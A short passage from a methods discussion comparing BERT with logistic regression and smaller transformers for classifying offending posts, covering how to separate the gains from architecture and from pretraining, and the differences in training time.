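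Even then, a win for BERT would not show how much its architecture contributed, because BERT is also pretrained on a huge amount of other text. Two further models would help separate the effects of architecture and pretraining. One is a logistic regression on the embeddings that BERT produces before any fine-tuning. If it beats the logistic regression on words, the pretrained embeddings are better inputs, and any further gain from fine-tuning is a separate effect. The other is a transformer with the same architecture as BERT but random starting weights, which would show how well the architecture performs without pretraining. The Weibo study's transformer trained from scratch can't show this because it is also much smaller than BERT.

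Training time also matters when choosing a model. Ze and colleagues trained the small transformer in minutes, while BERT took hours on a powerful graphics processor. Lin and colleagues tuned and trained a linear model in about a minute on the first human rights dataset, compared with five hours for BERT. If a platform finds that two models catch about the same number of offending posts at the threshold it will use, it can reasonably pick the one that trains faster without knowing which architecture is better in general.
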